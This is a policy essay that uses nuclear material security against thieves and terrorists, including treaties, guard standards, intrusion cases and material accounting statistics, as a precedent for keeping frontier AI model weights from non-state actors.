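# Nuclear Security Against Non-State Actors as a Precedent for Limiting Who Holds Frontier AI Weights

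## Keeping weapons material and model weights from non-state actors

Nuclear security is the effort to protect nuclear material and sites from thieves, smugglers, saboteurs and terrorists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines it as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, illegal transfer and similar acts. Governments have worked on this for half a century, and several have kept their own nuclear weapons throughout. Some AI developers and officials now favour a comparable limit for the most capable AI models, which would prevent criminals and terrorists from getting a copy even if a major state could.

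A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a smuggling ring. The UN Security Council gave the term legal weight in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which applies it to anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* describes this as a broader concept than "terrorist", which is useful because a uranium smuggler may only want money. The reference to lawful authority also matters because companies that run reactors under licence or build AI models are not states, but people who talk of denying things to non-state actors do not mean them.

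### Why the material is the bottleneck

Every nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Specialists call both weapons-usable material, and neither can be mined directly. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. An enrichment plant raises that share, typically with gas centrifuges, and most regulators count uranium as weapons-usable from 20 per cent upwards. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel.

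Even states have had trouble with these industrial projects. In the US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an expert committee judged that non-state actors are not capable of building and running such plants. Weiner (2011), in *Nuclear Security 2012*, concluded that theft is therefore their only practical route, and quoted John Kerry from the 2004 US presidential campaign: "no material, no bomb, no nuclear terrorism." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Terrorism Overview* adds a second route, since a group could buy material that someone else had stolen.

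Building a device from the material is hard, but most assessments rate it as less of an obstacle than getting the material. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote as early as 1977 that a small group could possibly design a crude device if it had the material. The National Academies now rate getting enough material as the largest barrier, ahead of expertise. They expect a crude device to be unreliable and weak compared with a military weapon, but still able to kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists about how AI models might help an attacker. It also treats access to material as the main bottleneck.

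A group might also try to steal a finished weapon. Weiner thought this unlikely for large strategic warheads, which states guard heavily and track closely, but was somewhat more worried about smaller battlefield weapons. Governments have spent more on securing weapons material than finished weapons, partly because the material is kept in more kinds of places and is less well guarded.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences considers it highly unlikely that a hostile state would give terrorists a weapon or the material for one, because investigators might trace it and the retaliation would destroy the regime. It therefore concludes that nuclear terrorism is preventable if states keep their stockpiles under tight control. The National Academies are more concerned that war, political instability, corruption or a financial crisis could give a state an incentive to help a terrorist group, which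 would make an attack much more likely to succeed. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the American Academy's conclusion depends on tight control, and a government that controls its stockpile well in ordinary years may lose control of it in a crisis.

According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world held about 1,810 tonnes of weapons-usable material at the start of 2025, roughly 1,240 tonnes of it highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes separated plutonium. The National Academies count 22 countries with at least a kilogram of one or the other. So the bottleneck applies only to production. Very few organisations can make the material, but a great deal of it already exists, and a bomb would take a tiny fraction of it.

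### Nonproliferation and nuclear security

Nuclear nonproliferation policy aims to limit which states have nuclear weapons, while nuclear security policy aims to keep weapons and material from non-state actors. People often speak of these two aims as one.

The central instrument of nonproliferation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The reference article *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* lists the five as China, France, the Soviet Union (succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states get them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire such weapons,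 and they accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, to show that they comply.

The arrangement was formally provisional, since Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it has persisted. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states and an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and finds that all nine states strengthened their arsenals during 2025. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, the four beyond the treaty's five, armed themselves outside it.

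The Non-Proliferation Treaty barely addresses theft. Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring a weapon to "any recipient whatsoever", which would include a terrorist group, but no article requires a state to guard its nuclear material. That duty came from separate treaties on physical protection, meaning the guards, barriers, detection and response that prevent theft or sabotage.

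IAEA inspections do not fill the gap either. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) argued that even professionals were confusing the IAEA's work with a state's own protection of its sites, and were using the wrong equipment as a result. The two jobs involve different adversaries. An IAEA inspector has to suspect the government, which owns the building, employs the guards and can use a whole country's resources to hide what it is doing. A site manager has to suspect thieves, terrorists and disloyal employees. Guards can be a serious obstacle to a gang, but not to the government that employs them. The paper estimated that a state can muster between a million and a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group can. That estimate is loose, but a state plainly has far more of both.

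According to the panel's figures, international inspections cover only a small part of the material that needs securing. States without nuclear weapons own about 4 tonnes of the world's highly enriched uranium and 47 tonnes of its separated plutonium, together under 3 per cent of all weapons-usable material. Only about 170 tonnes, less than a tenth of the total, is under international safeguards or monitoring of any kind. Protecting the rest from theft depends on how well the nuclear-armed states guard their own stores, with no outside inspector to check.

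A policy can fail to stop states from getting nuclear weapons and still keep those weapons from terrorists. When North Korea built its bomb, nonproliferation failed, but no terrorist was any closer to having one. The two aims still affect each other, because each new nuclear-armed state adds sites to guard and another government that might collapse.

The world tolerates nuclear-armed states but not a single nuclear-armed terrorist group, partly because nobody could disarm the states and partly because states and terrorists want different things. Weiner observed that states have historically sought a whole weapons programme, for deterrence or prestige, whereas a non-state group would want one or a few usable weapons quickly, to punish or coerce. A government also has territory and a regime to lose. The threat of retaliation that the American Academy relies on is much less likely to deter a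 group with neither.

### Model weights and the organisations that hold them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. The developer's computers adjust these weights during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

Model weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. A study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models and prices are now old, but a thief with the weights skips the expensive stage, much as a thief with enriched uranium skips the enrichment plant.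 The thief still needs computers and knowledge of the model's structure, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights.

A weight holder is any organisation with a full copy of the weights. The developer is always one, and it may create others, for instance by giving a copy to a partner that hosts the model. Ordinary customers are not weight holders, because they only send queries to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can monitor their queries, refuse requests and close their accounts. It has none of these controls over a thief with his own copy, and RAND says that abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring" then becomes quite feasible.

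Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. RAND notes that once the weights are public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. Weights can be kept from non-state actors only if the developer doesn't publish them, so a decision to publish is also a decision to give terrorists and criminals access, whether or not the developer sees it that way. RAND wants developers to weigh a model's risks before releasing it, but concedes that assessing large-scale risks from AI is a young field.

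RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Lackner and Kara quote the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as saying that the set of such models will shift as the field progresses. Unlike uranium enriched to weapons grade in 1960, which is still weapons-grade, a model at the frontier today will be ordinary before long. Other developers may by then have matched it and published their weights, so anyone who proposes to keep a frontier model from criminals has to specify how long the restriction should last.

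### Tiered denial

Tiered denial is security that aims to stop attackers below a stated level of capability and accepts that stronger ones may succeed.

Suppose a criminal gang and a leading intelligence service both want a copy of a developer's new frontier model. The gang wants to run frauds with it or sell it. The developer has a competent security team, gives few employees access to the weights and closely monitors the systems that store them. The gang has a modest budget and needs a return on it, so after some failed attempts it turns to an easier victim. The intelligence service has far more specialists, years to spend and a budget that doesn't need to produce a profit. The developer believes it would probably fail to stop the service and says so, but it releases its products anyway because it can keep the gang out. This is tiered denial, and it requires the developer to have worked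 out which attackers it can stop.

RAND defines five classes of attacker and matching security levels. It cautions that the classes are thresholds along a continuum. That makes it hard to draw a line between them, because gangs differ in skill, can hire people, and in some cases also work for governments.

What the stronger attacker does after the theft matters even more. An intelligence service that steals a model also holds the weights, so the gang now has two places to steal them from, and the developer controls only one. Accepting theft by a state therefore means betting that the state will guard its copy about as well as the developer guarded the original, and that it will not sell, share or publish the weights.

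Nuclear policy arrived at a similar tolerance for a different reason. States with the means to become nuclear powers could produce their own material, so guards at a storage site seldom had to worry that a foreign government would try to take it. They could prepare for thieves, terrorists and disloyal staff. An organization that holds model weights has to expect both foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs to try to steal the same file.

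### What the nuclear record has to settle

The National Academies know of no terrorist group that has acquired a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device. Guards, inventories and treaties may have prevented this, but it could also be that hardly any group seriously tried, that those that tried failed for reasons of their own, or that luck played a part. The American Academy points out that in virtually all known thefts of nuclear material, nobody had noticed the loss until the authorities seized the material, and that a group might have kept its progress secret. The record is therefore weaker evidence that security worked than it first appears, and only the individual cases can show how much security contributed.

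If denial worked for nuclear material, the reasons it worked may not apply to model weights. Stolen uranium is missing from the store, and the thief has only that amount to use or sell, whereas someone who copies a set of weights leaves the original in place and can make as many further copies as he likes. If denial worked mainly because the material was scarce, AI developers may have little to borrow. They can borrow more if it worked mainly because of deliberate measures, such as keeping the material at fewer sites, vetting staff and helping the worst-guarded holders improve.

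## The physical protection treaties and how sites performed under them

The main treaty duty to guard nuclear material comes from the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which 58 states and the European Atomic Energy Community negotiated in Vienna between 1977 and 1979. It opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in February 1987. For nearly thirty years after that, its rules on guarding covered only nuclear material in international transport.

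### Guarding material on international journeys

The IAEA's edition of *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980) includes a record of the talks, which shows that the negotiators began with a draft whose title covered facilities as well as materials and transport. They later dropped facilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, explains that governments regarded protection inside a country's borders as that country's own business. They accepted a binding standard only for civil material being transported between countries.

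Each party must protect such shipments on its territory, and on its ships and aircraft, "as far as practicable". It may not export nuclear material, or import it from a country outside the Convention, without assurances that the shipment will have the required protection. Countries outside the Convention therefore have to meet the standard whenever they trade with a member.

The Convention's criminal law provisions also covered civil material within a party's own borders. Every party must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, obtain it by fraud or demand it with threats, and must prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory. Parties must also warn other affected states of a theft and help to recover the material. The Convention therefore required governments to punish the theft of plutonium from a domestic store, but it set no standard for guarding that material.

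The Convention sorts material into three categories by type and amount, and Category I has the strictest protection rules.

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | between 500 g and 2 kg | between 15 g and 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | between 1 kg and 5 kg | between 15 g and 1 kg |
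| Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | none | 10 kg or more | between 1 kg and 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | none | none | 10 kg or more |

The weights for enriched uranium include only the uranium-235 in it. Category III material needs a storage area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I material, only people vetted for trustworthiness may enter the storage area, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force. Escorts must also keep Category I shipments under constant watch.

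The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still gives these thresholds for plutonium and enriched uranium in *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of its export and import rules.

### The 2005 Amendment

Concern about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led governments to reopen the question of domestic protection. On 8 July 2005 the parties adopted an amendment by consensus, as the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021) records. To enter into force, it needed ratification by two thirds of the parties, which meant 102 states by the time the threshold was met. The United States ratified in July 2015 and Pakistan in March 2016, and the Amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption.

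The Amendment requires each party to run a protection system for civil nuclear material in use, storage and transport, and for civil nuclear facilities. The system must guard against theft and sabotage, locate and recover missing material quickly, and limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds. It also adds smuggling nuclear material across a border and sabotaging a nuclear facility to the list of crimes.

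The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, prints in full the twelve "Fundamental Principles" for how a state should do this. One calls for a regulator with effective independence from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Another requires several layers of protection, which an intruder would have to get through in turn. Under a third, a state should base protection on its current evaluation of the threat. None of the twelve specifies a number of guards, a response time or a type of barrier, and states need apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

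By July 2025 the Convention had 165 parties, of which 138 had also joined the Amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* also lists 138 parties to the Amendment, including all 22 countries with weapons-usable material except Iran and North Korea.

The treaty has a large membership for a security treaty, but many parties do not fully comply. NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) found that 73 parties were meeting their obligation to protect material and facilities effectively and 58 were not. The number complying had nearly doubled since the previous edition.

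### What the treaties leave to each state

The Amendment does not apply to material "used or retained for military purposes", or to any facility that contains it. Its preamble only records an understanding that such material is stringently protected and will continue to be. The military exclusion helps explain why eight of the nine nuclear-armed states could join, since the Amendment did not cover their weapons stores.

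Excluding non-civilian material also leaves most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material outside the only treaty written specifically to protect it. In 2016 NTI estimated that military and other non-civilian material made up 83 per cent of the total. That share has probably fallen somewhat as civil plutonium stocks have grown, but it is still a large majority. Security Council Resolution 1540 imposes a general duty of physical protection on all states, but it sets no detailed standard.

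The Convention provides for no outside inspections, even of the civil part. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they may opt out, and NTI lists 17 that have done so, including China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The IAEA sends experts to review a country's security only if the country invites them.

An IAEA document known as INFCIRC/225 provides the detail that the treaties lack. The agency first published it under that number in 1975 and has revised it five times, most recently in 2011. Its recommendations, which states are free to depart from, cover matters such as access control, searches, alarms and response forces, and are graded by the same three categories. Under an early revision, the design of a particular site was expected to vary where circumstances called for a different level of protection.

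Recommendations can still become obligations if a supplier insists on them. A country that wants to buy US nuclear material must show that it will protect the material to a level comparable with INFCIRC/225, which is why the NRC's export rules reproduce the category table. This puts some pressure on importers to follow the guidance, but almost none on a nuclear-armed state that makes its own material.

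When NTI launched its 2014 index of nuclear security, its president, Joan Rohlfing (2014), said that the world had no common standards, no body with a mandate for oversight and no way of holding countries to account. The Amendment has since supplied some common principles, but the other two gaps remain. Governments have a legitimate reason to resist outside oversight, because an inspector who learns how a site is guarded has information that a thief would pay for. But secrecy also allows a government to claim that its sites are well protected when they aren't.

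### The design basis threat

Nuclear operators usually plan security around a design basis threat, a written description of the attacker they must be able to defeat, because a site manager cannot prepare for every conceivable attacker.

Police and security agencies first use intelligence to assess which groups might attack a nuclear site, how many people they could send, what weapons and training they have, whether they are willing to die and whether an insider might help them. An insider is someone with authorised access who steals, leaks or assists an outsider. The regulator then decides how much of this threat the operator must defend against and how much the state will handle. It describes the operator's share as a composite attacker, which need not match any real group.

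The operator designs its defences around that attacker. Alarms have to detect intruders early enough, and barriers have to slow them for long enough, that armed guards arrive before the intruders reach their goal. Barriers are of little use without alarms, because the guards won't know to come. Mock attacks test whether the plan works, and the regulator updates the assumed attacker as real attackers change.

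US rules describe two kinds of attack that commercial nuclear sites must defend against, sabotage and theft of the most sensitive material. In both, the attackers are well trained and willing to kill and die, and they may work in several teams and have inside help. The published rule also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but the NRC does not publish the number of attackers or the details of their weapons.

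The NRC has described its design basis threat as the largest threat against which a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend, so the definition depends on what guards can do as well as on what terrorists might do. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had revised the threat after 2001. It found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the nuclear industry objected, and that the process created the appearance that the threat was based partly on what companies thought they could feasibly defend against. The NRC disputed this reading. Any such system has this difficulty, because defending against a stronger attacker costs the operator more money, and the operator knows that cost far more precisely than anyone knows the threat.

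### Attacks by an enemy of the United States

American law goes further and exempts some operators from defending against a whole class of attacker. The exemption is in section 50.13 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.13). The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted it in 1967 during a dispute over the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida. An objector had argued that the plant's owner should protect it against an attack from nearby Cuba. The commission disagreed, and a federal appeals court upheld its position in 1968.

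The rule covers applicants for a licence, or a licence amendment, to build and operate a "production or utilization facility", which in practice mainly means nuclear reactors and plants that separate plutonium. Applicants do not have to provide design features or other measures against attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Nor do they have to protect the facility from the effects of weapons US forces use to defend the country.

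This rule is close to a legal form of tiered denial. The company must be able to defeat the attackers described in the design basis threat, but it may operate even though a foreign army could overwhelm its guards. But three features of the rule limit the comparison.

The rule deals with attacks on a facility and does not mention theft. It does not permit a company to let a foreign government steal plutonium. It mentions neither the private fuel plants that hold highly enriched uranium for the US Navy, which operate under a different part of the regulations, nor the government's own weapons sites. It mainly affects reactors, where the usual worry is a release of radiation.

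It also sorts attackers by allegiance, whereas tiered denial sorts them by capability. It would count a few saboteurs from a poor country as an enemy, but not a better-equipped criminal gang. The words "or other person" make the boundary even less clear, since they might cover a terrorist group at war with the United States. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it left out deliberate attacks by aircraft, reasoning that aviation security and the military were responsible for preventing them. Two years later it required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner's impact. The NRC has therefore drawn the line more by practical judgements about who can stop which attacks than by the word "enemy".

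Most importantly, the rule makes someone else responsible for stopping the stronger attacker. When the commission considered a Cuban attack on Turkey Point, it concluded that national defence was the job of the armed forces, which already had ships, aircraft and a deterrent for the purpose. An operator has a much weaker case for disclaiming responsibility for an attacker if nobody else is stopping that attacker.

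Some attackers now fall between state and non-state actors. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, Roecker, NTI's vice-president for nuclear materials security, describes governments that arm groups they do not fully control.

Roecker points to the Iranian-backed Houthi forces in Yemen, which used at least 20 drones and several cruise missiles in 2019 to disable half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The attackers were a non-state group, but a private guard force could not have stopped them.

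### Pelindaba, 2007

In the early hours of 8 November 2007, four armed men got through the electrified perimeter fence at Pelindaba, the South African nuclear research centre west of Pretoria. The site stored highly enriched uranium from the country's former weapons programme, enough for several bombs. The men went to the emergency control centre, where they shot and wounded an officer who had resisted them. They left the way they had come after roughly 45 minutes. A second group approached from another side the same night, exchanged fire with a guard and fled.

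Almost every layer of security in front of the control centre failed. The intruders got past the fence, and cameras picked them up, but nobody watching the screens raised the alarm. The men also seemed to know their way around, which led to suspicions of inside help. No court has convicted anyone of the break-in, and the intruders' purpose remains unknown.

The operator, the South African Nuclear Energy Corporation, suspended some of its security staff and upgraded the site's defences. IAEA experts visited in January 2008 at the government's invitation and found no evidence that the intruders had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas. South African officials treated the affair as a burglary, and they may have been right about the motive. Still, the intruders spent three quarters of an hour inside the site, which showed that a better-informed thief could do so too. The break-in did not test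 the uranium store's own defences.

The Convention's transport standard did not apply to any of this. The Amendment would have applied, but it did not enter into force until nearly nine years later, and South Africa accepted it only in February 2024. In NTI's 2023 index, South Africa scored 36 out of 100 for security and control measures, four points more than in 2012. Among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, only North Korea and Iran scored lower.

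### Y-12, 2012

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the main US store of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and walked up to the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on the outer wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with a hammer. A single guard eventually drove up.

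A month later, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the fence sensors had worked, but guards were used to frequent false alarms and responded slowly. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months and was part of a backlog of repairs. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. One contractor employed the guards and another maintained the equipment, so the guards could not order repairs to the cameras they depended on.

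Production stopped for about two weeks. The department removed the guard company, put the guards and the equipment under a single contractor, and repaired the cameras and sensors. A jury convicted the activists of sabotage and damaging government property, though an appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions in 2015.

The activists never entered the building and had no means of testing its thick walls and internal defences. Officials could fairly say that the uranium had stayed secure. But early detection and response, on which the rest of the design relies, failed against three people with no weapons and no inside help, who were far less capable than any plausible design basis threat.

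Earlier tests had not exposed the weakness, and some of them were unreliable. The inspector general reported in 2004 that Y-12 guards had seen the plans for a 2003 mock attack before it took place. Mock attacks also tend to test how guards fight once they know an attack is coming, more than whether a tired guard will investigate an alarm after many false ones.

The Convention and its Amendment do not cover Y-12 because it is a military site. No binding international standard applied to the guarding of either site, so neither break-in was a failure to meet one. The break-ins also do not show that such a standard would have helped, because the United States had detailed rules and plenty of money to enforce them. Working backwards from the changes reported in NTI's 2023 index gives the United States the highest 2012 score of all 22 countries for security and control measures.

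### The Nuclear Security Index

That mismatch arises because NTI and the research firm Economist Impact compile the NTI Nuclear Security Index from published laws, regulations, treaty commitments and similar public evidence, which cannot show whether a site's cameras work. The index scores countries with weapons-usable material on how much they hold, their security rules, their international commitments, their domestic legal capacity and their political risks.

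The 2023 edition of the index was the first to find that nuclear security had worsened in the countries with the most to protect. Their median score fell by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. Eight countries, including France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom, had increased their stocks of nuclear material. The index found no progress on preventing insider threats or on security culture, meaning how seriously staff take security day to day.

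The country scores show that this decline had little to do with weaker security rules. Between 2020 and 2023, the score for security and control measures stayed the same in 17 of the 22 countries, rose in four and fell only in France, by one point. Larger stocks, weaker international commitments and political instability account for most of the drop. These still matter, because more material in a less stable country is harder to protect.

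The latest edition, NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026), came out on 15 September 2026 and gave the largest holders lower scores. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), reported that the US score had dropped by ten points to 66, the largest fall for any country since the index began. Russia fell by seven points to 47, after producing about four more tonnes of weapons-usable material since 2023. North Korea came last with 25. SBS's starting figure of 76 for the United States differs from the 74 that NTI gave it in 2023, probably because NTI has recalculated its older scores. Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026) mentions such a recalculated baseline for the United Arab Emirates.

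By contrast, the Emirates' score for security and control measures at nuclear facilities rose from 66 to 86 in three years, after they tightened requirements for staff vetting, cybersecurity and facility protection. NTI says more generally that a new set of countries is taking the lead as those with the greatest responsibility retreat. The Emirates' progress is welcome, but they hold less than a kilogram of weapons-usable material, so improvements there cannot make up for a decline in Russia or the United States.

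NTI attributes the American fall mainly to the NRC's loss of political independence after President Trump issued executive orders demanding a sweeping reorganisation of the agency. SBS adds that the administration's cost-cutting office reduced the NRC's staff by about a tenth. The NRC decides which attackers commercial sites must be able to defeat and checks whether their guards can do it. A regulator under pressure to cut the industry's costs may find it harder to insist on either, though the orders did not immediately make any commercial site easier to enter, because the NRC does not guard the sites itself.

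## Material accounting and the losses it can miss

Guards and alarms are meant to stop a theft in progress. An operator also needs to detect when material is already missing, perhaps because an employee has taken it a few grams at a time. It does this through material accounting, which means measuring and recording nuclear material so that a loss shows up as a shortfall.

Accounting is fairly easy at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is hardest at uranium enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and factories that make fresh fuel, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable*. These facilities, called bulk plants, handle gases, liquids and powders that staff have to measure rather than count, and no measurement is exact.

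### The material balance

At intervals, traditionally once a year, the staff of a bulk plant stop work, clean out as much of the equipment as they can and measure everything on the site. They then compare the result with their records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,480 kg and finds 405 kg at the end. It should have 420 kg, so the material unaccounted for is 15 kg. Someone may have stolen it, but a scale may also have read slightly high when the material came in, a clerk may have made a mistake, or some plutonium may have gone out with the waste or stuck inside the pipes. The figure is almost never exactly zero, and in some years it is negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

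Material stuck in equipment can add up to a large amount. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up in the sealed work boxes by 1994. The operator had to shut the plant and clean it to show that the plutonium was still there.

The method also assumes that a theft leaves less behind, which is not true of a copied file.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

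Since some shortfall is normal, inspectors need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses a planning figure called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of building a first nuclear device cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment before use in a device, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

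*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, stresses that these figures differ from critical masses because they include material a builder would lose in processing. Some critics, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, have argued that a competent builder would need less. The physical protection rules already use lower amounts, with Category I starting at a quarter of a significant quantity of plutonium. Lower amounts make sense for theft because a thief can steal again or combine the material with someone else's.

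The IAEA also sets timeliness goals, the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. These are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes a state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon and only has to convert the diverted material. Detection should take about as long as that conversion, because after that it would be too late for other governments to prevent the state from getting a weapon.

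These goals are demanding given what can be measured at a large plant. In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal.

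### How large a loss can go unseen

If a reprocessing plant handles 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation (sigma) of that error is 75 kg. If nobody takes anything, the material unaccounted for will fall within 75 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

The inspectors have to choose a shortfall at which to raise the alarm. If they will tolerate a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, a normal distribution puts that threshold at 1.645 sigma, or about 123 kg. Now suppose that someone removes an amount L. The measured shortfall will scatter around L instead of around zero, with the same sigma. For it to exceed the threshold 95 per cent of the time, L must lie another 1.645 sigma above the threshold:

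L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma ≈ 3.3 sigma ≈ 250 kg

This is about 30 significant quantities of plutonium. The chance of an alarm for smaller losses falls off quickly.

| Plutonium removed in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 6 per cent |
| 75 kg | about 9 | 26 per cent |
| 123 kg | about 15 | 50 per cent |
| 247 kg | about 31 | 95 per cent |

Removing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a first bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to 6. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much. If inspectors raised an alarm at any shortfall above zero, they would have a false alarm every second year on average and would still miss an 8 kg loss 46 per cent of the time. To detect that loss reliably with one balance a year, the plant would have to cut its measurement error to about 0.03 per cent.

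A false alarm may force an operator to stop production for months to look for material that never left the site, and an international inspector who raises one is in effect accusing a government of building a bomb. After a few false alarms, people start to explain shortfalls away.

### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

Closing the balance every month makes smaller losses detectable. The same plant handles 625 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is about 6 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 21 kg, between two and three significant quantities. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the error in measuring the material in the tanks and pipes when the balance is closed, which doesn't shrink with the interval. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, also give a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

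Monthly balances work best against someone who takes a lot at once. A thief could collect 8 kg in a year by taking about 0.7 kg a month, far below what a monthly test could detect. Inspectors can add up the twelve results, and if the errors are random they partly cancel, leaving a sigma of about 22 kg for the year and a detectable loss of about 71 kg. But if the error comes from a badly calibrated tank that reads high every month, the errors don't cancel and the yearly sigma is back at 75 kg.

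Inspectors therefore also use what the IAEA calls containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. Once they have measured a container's contents and sealed it, they can check the seal on the next visit instead of measuring again. Cameras show whether anyone has moved the containers between visits. The IAEA calls the resulting unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

However, seals and cameras do not measure nuclear material, so an intact seal preserves any error in the first measurement. A camera at a storeroom door will not record plutonium leaving through a pipe that the operator left off the drawings. Inspectors need access to the site to check seals and cameras, and if a seal breaks by accident or a camera fails, they have to measure the material again, subject to the same kinds of error. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement therefore makes accounting the fundamental measure,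 with containment and surveillance to complement it.

The agency may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear material or activities. This frees inspectors for other work, but the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center warns the IAEA against concentrating on such arrangements at the expense of better accounting at known plants. The warning is fair, since a finding about the government's intentions is weak evidence of whether plant employees are honest.

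### Diversion by a state and theft by an insider

The national regulator and the IAEA often use the same plant records, but the regulator is looking for theft and the IAEA is looking for diversion by the government. A government could order the operator to falsify the books or swap real material for dummies, so IAEA inspectors take their own measurements, attach their own seals and compare the results with the state's declarations. They report whether they can still conclude that the state has diverted no material. They do not have to find out who took any missing material, and they leave the response to other governments.

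An operator worried about an insider has different advantages from the IAEA because it controls the building and wants its accounts to be accurate. It can search people as they leave, install radiation detectors at the exits and forbid anyone to work alone with the material. It can also split the plant into small areas with separate accounts, so that it can trace a shortfall to a particular room and shift. But it needs to detect a theft much sooner than the IAEA does, ideally before the thief gets the material off the site.

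The US NRC requires plants that process weapons-usable material to run statistical tests on each stage of the process. For the most attractive material, these tests must have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the sudden loss of 5 kg of uranium-235, or 2 kg of plutonium, within three working days. The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235, or 8 kg of plutonium, within a month. Plants can meet the stricter US standard because each stage holds much less material than the whole plant, so a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to fewer kilograms.

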